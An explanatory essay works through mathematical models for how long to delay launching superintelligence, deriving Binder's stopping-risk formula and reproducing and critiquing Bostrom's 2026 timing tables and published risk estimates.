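# How long to delay a risky technological transition: running one model on different published inputs

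## The basic model: when another year of waiting stops paying

A risky technological transition is a one-off, irreversible step that could cause a catastrophe but, if it went well, would end dangers that people otherwise face every year. Most writing on the subject concerns superintelligence, an AI system that far outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. Such a system might wipe out humanity if built badly, or protect it from engineered pandemics, nuclear war or hostile AI if built well. Delay gives researchers time to make the step safer, but the other dangers continue, and one of them may cause a catastrophe first.

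How long to wait is a problem of optimal timing, and several authors have built small mathematical models of it. The simplest models lead to the same rule, which is to keep waiting as long as another year of safety work removes more risk than the year of waiting adds. But the resulting delays range from months to decades or longer, depending on the inputs.

### State risks and transition risks

The rule is based on a distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk comes from remaining in some condition, so the total risk grows with the time spent there. *State vs. step risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's topic guide, gives the example of asteroids. If nobody can deflect them, the chance that one of a certain size hits Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how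 long the move takes.

The entry credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), but notes that Nick Beckstead mentioned it in 2013. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), calls a step risk a transition risk. Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. The condition is the state risk and the surgery is the transition risk.

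Andy Fitch, interviewing Ord about his book, spoke of meeting state risks as fast as possible and managing transition risks as sustainably as possible. That works well enough when the risks are unrelated, but not when the transition would also end the state risk, because each year spent making the transition safer is another year of exposure to the state risk. The EA Forum entry gives no general presumption for or against postponing a transition risk, since the right choice depends on the details of each case.

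The same entry also argues that most existential risk (risk of extinction, or of a comparably permanent disaster) comes from transitions, because natural risks are mostly state risks, while human-made risks tend to be step risks and are much the larger group. This inference is loose, since nuclear war is human-made, yet its danger accumulates every year that the arsenals exist. A low estimate of asteroid and volcano risk therefore does not settle how dangerous it is to wait.

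In 2014, Bostrom thought waiting was fairly safe. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on his book, he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low relative to the step risk from AI, which was a big reason he considered fast progress in computer hardware undesirable. But to calculate how many years to wait, one also has to know how quickly waiting makes the step safer.

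### Binder's assumptions

Damon Binder published a model with these ingredients in 2021. Binder, a physicist by training, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later became a senior researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, according to his AI Frontiers author page, *Damon Binder*. He wrote about superintelligence but pointed out that the same trade-off arises elsewhere. A new biological capability might raise the risk of pandemics briefly but then lower it permanently, and a geoengineering project might end climate risk or, if done badly, cause a catastrophe of its own.

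He makes three assumptions. First, humanity faces some background rate of extinction while it waits. Second, it can launch a superintelligent system at any moment, and that system will be either aligned (it pursues what its makers intended) or not. An aligned system brings about a "win-state", in which humanity achieves its full potential and the background danger ends, while an unaligned one causes extinction. Third, the only goal, called the survival objective, is to maximise the probability of reaching the win-state, which requires humanity to survive both the wait and the transition.

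The basic model leaves out several considerations. It treats all win-states as equally good, so a slower, better-prepared launch is better only because it is less likely to fail. It gives no weight to people's lives before the launch because the value of what follows is so much greater. Untreated disease and forgone wealth therefore don't count as harms of delay. Binder also leaves out s-risks, outcomes that involve suffering on an enormous scale and may be worse than extinction. He says that they would be straightforward to add but would make the model messier.

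Binder assumes that an attempt to build the system always produces one. This is unrealistic, but it matters only if failed attempts are expensive. If a failed attempt costs little and leaves the world as it was, trying now is better than doing nothing in exactly the cases where a successful build would be.

### The derivation

The version of the model that gives a formula has three inputs. The background hazard, δ, is the continuous yearly rate at which extinction occurs while the launch is delayed. The initial transition risk, p0, is the probability of catastrophe if the launch happened today. The safety-progress rate, γ, is the continuous yearly rate at which that risk falls as people work on it. Binder assumes that δ is constant and that the transition risk falls exponentially, by the same proportion each year.

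Consider the wait first. In a short interval dt, humanity goes extinct with probability δ·dt, so the probability S(t) of still being around at time t shrinks in proportion to itself:

dS/dt = −δS, which gives S(t) = e^(−δt)

The risk of a launch at time t is

p(t) = p0·e^(−γt)

and the launch succeeds with probability 1 − p(t). Humanity has to survive the wait and then the launch, so the overall probability of success is the product:

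W(t) = e^(−δt)·(1 − p0·e^(−γt))

The first factor falls with time and the second rises. To find out which is winning, differentiate:

W′(t) = e^(−δt)·[−p′(t) − δ(1 − p(t))]

The factor in front is always positive, so the sign depends on the bracket alone. Waiting a little longer pays as long as

−p′(t) > δ(1 − p(t))

The left side is the rate at which safety work is reducing the transition risk. The right side is the loss from delay, which is the background hazard (the annual chance of dying while waiting) multiplied by 1 − p, the chance that the launch would have succeeded. We multiply by 1 − p because someone who dies before the launch loses only the prospects it offered. Since 1 − p is less than one, waiting is always justified if the transition risk is falling by more percentage points a year than the background hazard, though it can also be justified when the risk is falling somewhat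 more slowly.

So far nothing depends on the exponential curve. Binder's condition for the best moment is that the chance of a safe launch is growing, in relative terms, at exactly the rate δ. With the exponential curve, the risk falls at the rate γp, so the condition for waiting becomes

γp > δ(1 − p), or p > δ/(δ + γ)

The right-hand side is the stopping risk, p*, the transition risk at which further waiting stops paying:

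p* = δ/(δ + γ)

The threshold p* is easier to read as odds. Dividing p* by 1 − p* gives δ/γ, the hazard-to-progress ratio, or κ. If the risk of a launch falls a hundred times as fast as background extinction accumulates, the best time to launch is when the odds of catastrophe are 1 to 100. The initial risk does not affect p*, so someone who starts from a 90% risk should launch at the same risk level as someone who starts from 20%, but will have to wait longer to reach it.

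How much further is the last step. Setting p0·e^(−γt) equal to p* and solving for t gives the optimal delay:

t* = (1/γ)·ln[p0(δ + γ)/δ]

If the starting risk p0 is at or below the stopping risk p*, the logarithm is zero or negative and the optimal delay is zero. Otherwise, the logarithm of p0/p* measures how far the risk must fall, and dividing it by γ gives the optimal delay in years.

In Binder's illustration, the transition risk falls by 10% a year and the background extinction rate is 0.1% a year, which gives a stopping risk of about 1%. He called any quantitative estimate here very speculative, and said he was surprised at how easily risks of a few percent could turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity. His surprise is fair, but the 1% follows from the two rates he chose. It isn't evidence that a real project could reduce its risk that far, or that anyone could tell if it had.

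### Eleven months or twenty-three years

With a transition risk of 10% today, a safety-progress rate of 10% a year and a background hazard of 1% a year, the stopping risk is 9.1% and the optimal delay is about 11 months. Lowering the hazard to 0.1% a year reduces the stopping risk to 1.0% and lengthens the optimal delay to about 23 years (calculated).

Comparing the gains and losses at the outset helps explain the gap. Safety work initially removes risk at γ·p0, or 1 percentage point a year. At the higher hazard, waiting loses 0.9 points a year, so it is barely worthwhile at first and stops being worthwhile within the year. At the lower hazard, waiting loses only 0.09 points a year, and the gain is eleven times the loss. At a progress rate of 10%, the risk halves about every seven years. Falling from 10% to 1% therefore takes a little over three halvings, or 23 years, while falling from 10%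 to 9.1% takes about a seventh of one halving.

The table follows the probability of success, W, through a longer range of waits (calculated).

| Years waited | Transition risk at launch | W, hazard 1% a year | W, hazard 0.1% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.0% | 90.00% | 90.00% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 90.05% | 90.86% |
| 5 | 6.1% | 89.35% | 93.47% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 87.16% | 95.36% |
| 23 | 1.0% | 78.66% | 96.75% |
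| 50 | 0.07% | 60.61% | 95.06% |

In the last row, the launch is almost perfectly safe, but both columns are past their peak. At the higher hazard, humanity has only about a 61% chance of surviving until the launch.

A progress rate of 10% in the formula is a continuous rate. If an author says that the risk falls by a tenth each year, the continuous rate is slightly higher, because an annual cut of a fraction g corresponds to γ = −ln(1 − g), which is 10.5% for one tenth. At the lower hazard, this correction shortens the delay from 23.1 years to 22.4, which hardly matters. At the higher hazard, it lengthens the delay from 11 months to 16 (calculated). The delay is more sensitive there because the starting risk is just above the stopping risk, so a small change in the stopping risk changes the gap between them by a large proportion.

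Doubling the initial risk adds one halving time to the delay, about seven years at this rate of progress, provided that waiting was already worthwhile. Raising the hazard always shortens the delay or leaves it at zero.

Faster safety progress can lengthen or shorten the delay. It lowers the stopping risk, which favors waiting for a safer launch, but it also brings the risk down to that level sooner. With an initial risk of 10% and a hazard of 0.1%, a progress rate of 1% a year gives a delay of about 9.5 years, 3% gives 38 years, 10% gives 23 years and 30% gives 11 years (calculated). Below roughly 0.9% a year, the delay is zero. People who think safety research is nearly useless and people who think it is about to succeed can therefore both recommend an early launch.

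### Whose hazard counts

Binder defines δ as the extinction rate for all of humanity, but notes that most actors care more about their own survival, or that of their ideals or descendants. A government that fears nuclear war may face destruction in many wars that humanity as a whole would survive. It therefore has reason to use a higher hazard than humanity's, which gives it a higher stopping risk. Suppose the government puts its own hazard at 1% a year and humanity's is 0.1%. With a progress rate of 10%, the government will launch at a risk of 9.1%, about nine times the stopping risk under the survival objective (calculated). It can do so without being reckless or mistaken about any fact, because it is applying the same equation to a different loss.

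The same reasoning applies to individuals, whose yearly chance of death is far higher than humanity's yearly chance of extinction. *Superintelligence 27* notes that a person-affecting perspective, which concerns the people who exist now, favours speed because they may die within the century and advanced technology might save them. Bostrom later based his 2026 model on this perspective, counting the life-years of people alive today instead of humanity's survival.

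Binder concludes from the gap between the two stopping risks that spreading a safety technique can raise existential risk. If the technique lowers the transition risk enough that a self-interested actor will launch, but not enough that humanity ought to, the launch may come too early. Economists call this general pattern risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* cites Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers responded to safer cars largely by driving more dangerously, and adds that such behaviour can in principle offset a safety gain partly, fully or more than fully.

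Sharing the technique would be harmful only in the "more than fully" case, which the basic model does not produce on its own. Suppose the transition risk is 12% and a newly published technique cuts it to 8%. The government in the example, whose stopping risk is 9.1%, launches at once. If the technique had stayed secret, the risk would have kept falling by 10% a year, and the government would have launched at 9.1% after about two years and nine months (calculated). Publication therefore brings the launch forward and lowers its risk from 9.1% to 8%.

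The effect does net harm only if something would otherwise have stopped that later launch. For example, research might have stalled with the risk still above the government's threshold, or a treaty might have come into force in the meantime. Both are possible, and Binder says only that spreading the technique "may" increase the risk, but his argument depends on the additional assumption that something like this would have happened.

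### Why the optimum can be only local

The test for waiting compares one instant with the next, which is enough to find the best launch time when the hazard is constant and the risk falls exponentially. The transition risk then falls steadily and crosses the stopping risk at most once, so W rises until the crossing and falls afterward, and no later launch time is better. Binder notes that this does not hold in general, since launching may be better than waiting a little longer but worse than waiting a lot longer.

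Suppose the transition risk will stay at 10% for ten years, until a breakthrough in safety research cuts it to 2%. Because the risk isn't falling during the decade, the instant-by-instant test favors launching now, with a 90% chance of success. Waiting out the decade gives a 97% chance if the hazard is 0.1% a year, but only 88.7% if it is 1% (calculated). The test gives the same result at both hazards, so it is wrong at the lower one. Whenever progress might come in bursts, or the hazard might change, the only reliable method is to compare W across all the candidate dates. Other curves for the falling risk can also lead to different stopping rules.

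One result does survive whatever the curve looks like. If the background hazard never drops below some positive level, then humanity will eventually go extinct if it waits for ever, and Binder concludes that it should launch at some point however dangerous the system is, because any chance is better than none. The same reasoning puts a ceiling on the delay. Even a perfectly safe launch at time t is worth no more than the probability of surviving until t, while a launch today succeeds with probability 1 − p0. With δ now standing for the lowest level that the hazard ever reaches, no wait can beat launching today if it is longer than

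(1/δ)·ln[1/(1 − p0)]

For an initial risk of 10%, this limit is 10.5 years at a hazard of 1% and 105 years at a hazard of 0.1% (calculated). It does not depend on any assumption about safety research. In the stalled-research case with the higher hazard, the ten-year wait is just inside the limit, and the breakthrough would have to cut the risk to about 0.5% for the wait to break even.

Binder's conclusion that one should always launch eventually has a weak point. It assumes that without the transition, the yearly danger can never fall below some level above zero. If people could push that danger towards zero quickly enough by other means, through arms control or better defences against pandemics, the total danger over all future time would be finite, and humanity would have a real chance of surviving without ever launching. A sufficiently dangerous launch might then never be worth it.

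## Reproducing a published table before changing its inputs

Two authors who both write "10% a year" may mean slightly different things by it, and a difference in convention can then look like a disagreement about the world. To guard against this, one can first put the inputs from a published table into one's own version of the formula and check that it gives the published answers. If it does, a different answer later on must come from whichever input one has changed.

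The working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) suits this test because it sets out its algebra in appendices and gives results for a grid of 49 cases. Its objective differs from Binder's, so the basic formula needs a small extension first.

### Counting years of life

Binder maximises the probability that humanity comes through. Bostrom instead adds up the years that people alive today can still expect to live. Each person faces a constant yearly death rate, m0, until the launch. A successful launch lowers the rate to m1, and a failed one kills everyone. If r is the safety-progress rate (the γ of the basic model), a launch at time t leaves each person with an expected

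E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t)·(1 − p0·e^(−rt))/m1

years of life. The first term is the time lived before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1/m1, the life expectancy afterwards.

Bostrom sets m0 at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, which corresponds to 40 more years of life on average. He gets the 40 by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of roughly 73, and rounding. For m1 he uses 1/1400, which assumes that rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone at the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate, about 0.07% a year, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

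Differentiating E(t) gives the test for waiting. Another moment's delay pays as long as

r·p > m0·(1 − p) − m1

This is the basic rule with one new term, m1, which reduces the cost of waiting. A year spent waiting is still a year of life, worth 1/1400 of the prize, and Binder's objective gives no credit for it. Solving for the stopping risk, and then for the delay, gives

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

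t* = (1/r)·ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

As m1 shrinks towards zero, life after a successful launch becomes so long that the years before it hardly matter. Both expressions then reduce to those of the basic model, with an individual's death rate replacing humanity's extinction rate. At m1 = 1/1400, the formula is already close to that limit. When the risk falls by 10% a year, having endless life after the launch instead of an average of 1,400 years would shorten the delay by only 3.3 months (calculated).

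### Three cells, and how a wrong formula can pass

Bostrom states safety progress as the fraction g by which the risk falls each year, so r = −ln(1 − g). For an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the working is:

r = −ln(0.9) = 0.10536

p* = (0.025 − 0.000714)/(0.025 + 0.10536) = 0.1863

t* = ln(0.20/0.1863)/0.10536 = 0.67 years, or 8.1 months

With an initial risk of 50% and the same rate of progress, the stopping risk is unchanged and the delay is ln(0.50/0.1863)/0.10536, or 9.4 years. With an initial risk of 5% that falls by 90% a year, r is 2.3026, the stopping risk is 1.04% and the delay is 0.68 years, or 8.2 months. All three results match those in the web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong.

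Two easy mistakes in the formula are using g itself as the continuous rate and leaving out m1. To show whether the test can catch them, the table gives the delays calculated for the same cells with each mistake.

| Formula | 20% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 10% progress | 5% risk, 90% progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom's | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 8.2 months |
| m1 left out | 4.8 months | 9.1 years | 8.0 months |
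| g used as the rate | 3.5 months | 9.5 years | 8.6 months |
| Both mistakes | Launch now | 9.2 years | 8.2 months |

In the last column, the two mistakes cancel out, so the result matches the published figure. Anyone who checked only that cell would have accepted a formula that gives no delay where Bostrom gives eight months. Every mistake shows up in the first column, because its initial risk of 20% is just above the stopping risk of 18.6%, where the delay is most sensitive. A useful check therefore includes at least one cell near that threshold.

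### The cell that does not match

Of the 49 cells in the table, 48 match the formula to the printed precision (calculated). The exception is the cell for an initial risk of 95% and safety progress of 1% a year, where the web version gives a delay of 14.3 years. The formula gives a stopping risk of 69.3% and a delay of ln(0.95/0.6929)/0.01005, which is 31.4 years (calculated).

The neighbouring cell, for an initial risk of 80%, also has 14.3 years, which matches the formula. Two different initial risks can't have the same positive delay if the safety work proceeds at the same speed, because the higher risk takes longer to bring down to the same level. At 1% a year, getting from 95% down to 80% takes ln(0.95/0.80)/0.01005, or 17.1 years. Adding that to 14.3 gives the 31.4 years that the formula requires for 95%. The web version's other tables show the same gap. For example, the two cells are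 75.8 and 92.9 years with a 3% discount rate, and 102.5 and 119.6 years with a 5% rate.

Most likely, somebody copied the value from the adjacent cell. The error may be in the paper itself or only in its web version. Both are labeled "version 1.0", but their texts differ. Where the PDF has "becomes clear" in its claim that a reasonably early launch raises life expectancy, the web version has "becomes plausible". The PDF's tables are images that a text search cannot read, so calling this an error in the paper would require checking the cell by eye, both there and in LessWrong's own copy. The correct value for later calculations is 31.4 years. Using it does not undermine Bostrom's general conclusion that most delays are short, since he already makes an exception for cases with a very high initial risk and slow progress.

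### An average of forty years is not a yearly death rate of 2.5%

Matching the table shows only that the formula is the same. The inputs may still be wrong, and one looks too high for its role in the model.

A constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives an average of 40 more years of life. But real death rates rise with age, and the median age is only a little over 30, so most people alive today will die decades from now. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or a little under 0.8% of some 8 billion people. Someone deciding whether to wait a few months or years needs the death rate over that period.

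The test for waiting still works when the death rate changes over time, as long as m0 is the rate at that moment. Lowering m0 from 2.5% to 0.8% cuts the stopping risk in the first cell from 18.6% to about 6% and lengthens the delay from 8.1 months to about 11 years (calculated). The exact delay would be somewhat shorter, because people alive today would die at a rising rate as they aged. Even so, the 8.1-month result depends heavily on the assumption that an average person is as likely to die this year as in 30 years.

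The size of the gain in life expectancy also matters if it is small enough. Bostrom considers a launch that leaves ageing untreated and raises remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60. He finds that launching now is better than never launching up to a risk of 33.3% in this case, compared with 97.1% when life expectancy rises to 1,400 years. Using the smaller gain in the timing formula, with m0 back at 2.5%, lengthens the delay from 8.1 months to 10.8 years (calculated).

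The best launch date also varies between individuals. Someone who can expect only ten more years has a stopping risk of about 48% at 10% yearly progress, so they would launch immediately at a risk of 20% (calculated). A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that a success would bring. While that lasts, she loses nothing by waiting in this model and gains from every improvement in safety. Bostrom accepts that such conflicts exist and argues that a planner who gives extra weight to the worst off should lean towards an earlier date, since the old and the sick have less to lose and less time to wait for better odds.

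### Why impatience can delay a launch or hasten it

Next, Bostrom lets people care less about years that lie further in the future. This pure time preference, at a rate ρ, changes the formula to

t* = (1/r)·ln[p0(m0 + ρ + r)/(m0 − m1)]

With an initial risk of 50%, safety progress of 1% a year and no discounting, the stopping risk is 69.3%, so launching at once is optimal in the model. A discount rate of 3% lowers the stopping risk to 37.3% and lengthens the delay to 29.1 years, as in the published table.

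Discounting reduces the value of a successful launch far more than the value of life without one. At 3%, the 1,400 years after a successful launch are worth 32.6 discounted years, and the 40 years without one are worth 18.2 (calculated). The ratio between them falls from 35 to 1.8. Someone who counts only expected years would accept a 50% chance of death for 35 times as much life, but not for 1.8 times as much, so the best plan is to wait for better odds.

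The discount rate hardly matters when safety work is fast. If the risk halves each year, the delay for an initial risk of 50% is 3.9 years with or without the 3% discount rate. The rate matters more when safety work is very slow. For an initial risk of 99% that falls by 0.1% a year, the 3% table gives a delay of 825 years. At Bostrom's death rate, about nine of today's eight billion people would live to see that launch (calculated), so for an objective that counts only people now alive, the delay is effectively permanent.

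Bostrom then makes life after the launch better as well as longer. He gives a year before the launch a quality weight q0 and a year after it a weight q1. The stopping risk in his third appendix simplifies to

p* = [m0 + ρ − (q0/q1)(m1 + ρ)]/(m0 + ρ + r)

If later life is twice as good, the discounted prize doubles to 65.1 years, and even a 50% chance of it is worth more than the 18.2 years at stake. The stopping risk rises to 60.9%, and immediate launch is again optimal in the case with 50% risk and 1% progress.

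In the formula, impatience can also either lengthen or shorten the wait. When the two qualities are equal, the discount rate ρ cancels out of the numerator and remains only in the denominator, so raising it always lowers the stopping risk and lengthens the wait. The early years after a launch are then no better than the years before it, so an impatient person loses little by delaying the launch. When later life is better, the launch brings an immediate improvement, and impatience becomes a reason to launch sooner.

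Bostrom says that the effect reverses once the difference in quality is large enough. How large depends on the speed of safety work. Differentiating p* with respect to ρ shows that discounting brings the launch forward exactly when

r·(q1/q0 − 1) > m0 − m1

For a higher discount rate to shorten the delay, later life needs to be only about 1.23 times as good as present life at 10% safety progress a year, but about 3.4 times as good at 1% (calculated). The published tables, which include one set with later life twice as good, fit this condition. For an initial risk of 80%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 3% and then 5% lengthens the delay at 1% progress from 21.9 years to 27.1 and 31.4. At 10% progress, it shortens the delay from 12.2 years to 11.1 and 10.1. When safety work is slow, the launch happens at a high risk and puts much of present life at stake, so the discount rate matters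 most by reducing the value of later life. Fast work permits a launch at low risk, so the main drawback of waiting is that the better life starts later.

### A limit to what a better future can justify

In the model, even a very good future does not justify launching at any risk. The next table uses an initial risk of 95%, progress of 1% a year and a 3% discount rate, and raises only the quality of later life. The delays in the first three rows are also in the published tables. All other figures are calculated.

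| Later life compared with present life | Stopping risk | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally good | 37.3% | 92.9 years |
| 2 times as good | 60.9% | 44.2 years |
| 10 times as good | 79.8% | 17.3 years |
| 100 times as good | 84.1% | 12.2 years |
| 1,000 times as good | 84.5% | 11.7 years |
| No limit | 84.5% | 11.6 years |

The first doubling removes almost half a century from the delay, but all increases beyond a factor of 100 together remove about half a year. Once the prize is worth far more than present life, only the chance of getting it matters. A larger prize then raises the value of launching earlier and the value of launching more safely in the same proportion, so the balance between them doesn't change. In the limit, the stopping risk is (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r), which is the basic formula with impatience added to the death rate.

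This is also why quality barely matters without discounting. The 1,400 undiscounted years to be gained already far exceed the 40 at risk, so doubling their quality raises the stopping risk at 1% progress only from 69.3% to 70.3% (calculated).

### When the thousandth year is worth less than the tenth

All of this treats a life of 1,400 years as worth exactly 35 lives of 40 years. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, so he adds diminishing returns. He makes a person's utility proportional to discounted, quality-adjusted life-years raised to the power 0.74. He takes the exponent from health economics, where estimates of how people value length of life typically fall between 0.65 and 0.85. With this change, the best date no longer has a simple formula, and a computer has to search for it.

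The web version's results for an initial risk of 50% show how much each added ingredient changes the answer. Each row keeps the ingredients of the rows above it, except that the last row replaces the power function with an exponential one.

| Model | 1% progress a year | 10% progress a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Life-years only | Launch now | 9.4 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
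| With later life twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| With diminishing returns (power function) | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |
| With diminishing returns (exponential function) | Launch now | 7.4 years |

The right-hand column stays within about five years. The left-hand column jumps between zero and three decades, because at 1% progress a modest change in the stopping risk adds or removes decades of safety work. Bostrom regards the two versions of diminishing returns as broadly similar, and they are for most cells, but in the left-hand column one implies waiting and the other doesn't.

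With diminishing returns, the recommended delay at 20% risk and 1% progress is 4.2 days. At 5% risk, the same calculation gives about 12 minutes (calculated), which the table rounds to immediate launch. Bostrom measures life from today onwards, so a person who dies in an immediate launch counts as having had no life at all. Because a power function is extremely steep near zero, this alone makes the first few days of waiting very valuable. A model that included the decades people have already lived would not produce such short delays.

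Bostrom also reports the risk that remains at the recommended launch date. If the risk starts at 20% or more and falls by 10% a year, the remaining risk is between 17.9% and 21.6%, even with diminishing returns, so a long delay can still end in a launch with about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. The remaining risk rises slightly with the length of the wait, because people who have waited longer have already lived more years and lose less if the launch fails.

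### Whether only people now alive should count

That risk is acceptable in the model partly because the model doesn't count future descendants. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the catastrophe probability can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at the launch. Under his objective, a 20% chance that everyone dies is therefore as bad as the certain death of a randomly chosen fifth of the population. But in the second case four-fifths of humanity would survive and could have descendants, which extinction would make impossible.

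In the comments on the web version, Jan Kulveit objected that a count of life-years leaves out things that even people now alive want, such as happy lives for their children and the survival of the world. He also thought the surgery comparison was misleading, since a planner would choose the date of the operation without regard to the patient's preferences. And he expected people to quote the paper loosely in favour of speeding up AI, despite its statement that it supports no particular policy.

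Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct and wouldn't endorse it all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more plausible view, "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'", whose implications are worth working out separately. He said that concern for one's children favours a later launch, but concern for one's parents favours an earlier one, and that the surgery patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the odds. He granted that loose quotation was plausible. He said the wish that the world not end belonged in an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, which he had planned and then set aside.

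The main objection still holds despite this last concession. Love of parents and love of children may roughly cancel out when we ask which living people would prefer to wait, but not when we ask whether there will be any later generations, because both parents and children may care about that.

Another commenter, Oliver, went further and argued that the ethical premise already determines the answer. If one assumes that humanity may gamble almost anything on long life for the present generation, and that only AI can provide it, the model naturally favours gambling. By the same reasoning, he said, earlier generations should have staked everything on very slim chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future, so a view centred on present people describes their priorities less badly than one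 that weighs all possible future people equally. Oliver replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

The rejoinder is sound, but it concerns how much weight the view deserves, and Bostrom had not claimed that it deserves all of it. Oliver also overstates his case when he calls the rest of the paper dressing-up. With the premise fixed and later life no better than present life, the recommended delay still depends on the discount rate. For a 50% risk and 1% progress, it is zero without discounting, 29 years at a 3% rate and almost 56 years at 5%. He is right that the premise strongly affects the result, though, and the formula gives a rough measure of how much. In the cell with 20% initial risk and 10% yearly progress, replacing Bostrom's objective with the survival objective, and his death rate with Binder's illustrative extinction rate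 of 0.1% a year, lengthens the delay from 8.1 months to 29 years (calculated).

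## Putting published inputs on one scale

Other authors' numbers could change the recommended delay as much as Binder's did, but few are in a form that fits the formula. It takes a yearly hazard (δ), an initial risk (p0) and a rate of safety progress (γ). Authors tend to publish other quantities, such as the chance of disaster in a century, the danger of an 18-month burst of AI progress, or the benefit of a two-year pause.

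Changing the units takes one logarithm, which corrects for differences in time horizon but doesn't make the estimates comparable. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a web page that collects such estimates, warns that they differ in horizon, in what counts as doom, and in the conditions they assume.

### From a century's risk to a yearly hazard

If P is the chance of a catastrophe within n years and the danger is constant, the yearly hazard is

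δ = −ln(1 − P)/n

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. That is equivalent to a constant annual rate of −ln(5/6)/100, or about 0.18%. Dividing one in six by a hundred gives nearly the same figure, 0.17%.

What matters more is that Ord's total includes a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI, which is the danger that p0 is meant to measure. Leaving it in δ would count it twice, once as a cost of waiting and once as a cost of launching. If the dangers are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the chances of surviving each, so AI comes out by division:

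(5/6)/(9/10) = 0.926

The other dangers then have a 7.4% chance of ending humanity's prospects within the century, or 0.077% a year (calculated), which is less than half the original hazard.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, gives lower values. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record on shorter-term questions) put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.38%. The median expert gave 6% and 3%. Subtracting the AI risk and spreading the remainder over 78 years gives a hazard of 0.008% a year for the superforecasters and 0.040% for the experts (calculated). These hazards are approximate because the person with the median total risk may not be the one with the median AI risk. Part of the tenfold gap between Ord and the superforecasters comes from a difference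 in definition, since Ord also counts permanent collapse or oppression as existential catastrophes, while the tournament's figures cover only extinction.

The evidence is firmer for natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) concluded from how long *Homo sapiens* has survived that the yearly chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 (0.007%) and probably below 1 in 87,000 (0.0011%). These limits bound only one part of δ, since the survival record gives no evidence about weapons that people have had for less than a century. Ord's 0.077% is 67 times the 1 in 87,000 limit (calculated), so nearly all of it must come from dangers with little or no track record.

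### What a century's forecast leaves out

A forecast for the whole century may already assume that the transition takes place. Suppose a forecaster expects a successful launch in 20 years and thinks it will end the other dangers. If she puts the risk from those dangers at 7.4% this century, all of that risk falls in the first 20 years. The hazard while waiting is then 0.38% a year, instead of the 0.077% a year that comes from spreading the risk over the whole century (calculated). Forecasters rarely say whether they assume this, so the converted values may be too low.

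The basic model also has no separate term for political shocks. In an online exchange about how much existential risk to accept to avoid delay, one participant would accept about 0.1% to avoid another year's wait, in a world where the US government was already taking strong action against misaligned AI. The main reason was a chance of around 1% a year that a shock would occur that might leave powerful AI in the hands of a worse government. Without such shocks, the same person would accept only about 0.002%. The fifty-fold difference comes from a danger that kills nobody during the wait but makes the eventual launch riskier. One can include this danger by raising δ or by letting p rise after a shock, but the next calculations do neither.

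### Extinction or death

Changing what counts as the loss changes δ the most. A reader who accepts Ord's estimates would use 0.077% a year under the survival objective, but could use Bostrom's 2.5%, 32 times as high, under the person-affecting objective.

These two values do not conflict, because this reader, like the government that fears nuclear war, is applying the same formula to a different loss. Better mortality statistics or a better estimate of pandemic risk would not make the two values agree.

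Bostrom's 2.5% is about 310 times the superforecasters' 0.008%, and this gap has three parts (calculated). Ord's hazard is about ten times the superforecasters', and this is the part of the gap that evidence could in principle reduce. The share of people who die each year, 0.8%, is about ten times Ord's hazard, and this difference comes entirely from the choice of which loss to count. The remaining factor of three comes from Bostrom's use of a constant death rate.

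### Turning the effect of a pause into a rate

For safety progress, authors usually compare the risk with and without a delay. If waiting n years lowers the risk of a launch from pa to pb, then

γ = ln(pa/pb)/n

One online debate about pausing AI shows how hard it can be to get even two such numbers. A sceptic put the risk of human extinction from AI at 4% and doubted that a one-year pause would meaningfully reduce it, arguing that good safety research depends on feedback from building the technology and using it widely, which a pause would cut off. The sceptic gave no figure for the pause's effect, so anyone who assigns a γ to this view has to guess it.

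An advocate of pausing replied that a well-timed two-year pause would cut the risk of AI seizing power by around half, or maybe a third. Halving the risk in two years gives a γ of 35% a year, and cutting it by a third gives 20%.

The advocate's pause, however, would begin at about the point where AI systems could do all safety-relevant research themselves. It would hold general capability fixed but let people keep applying the technology, which addresses much of the sceptic's worry about feedback. It would happen only if AI would otherwise go from matching human AI researchers to far surpassing them in less than a year. The two-year figure is therefore an estimate for an unusually valuable period, and is weak evidence about an ordinary pause today.

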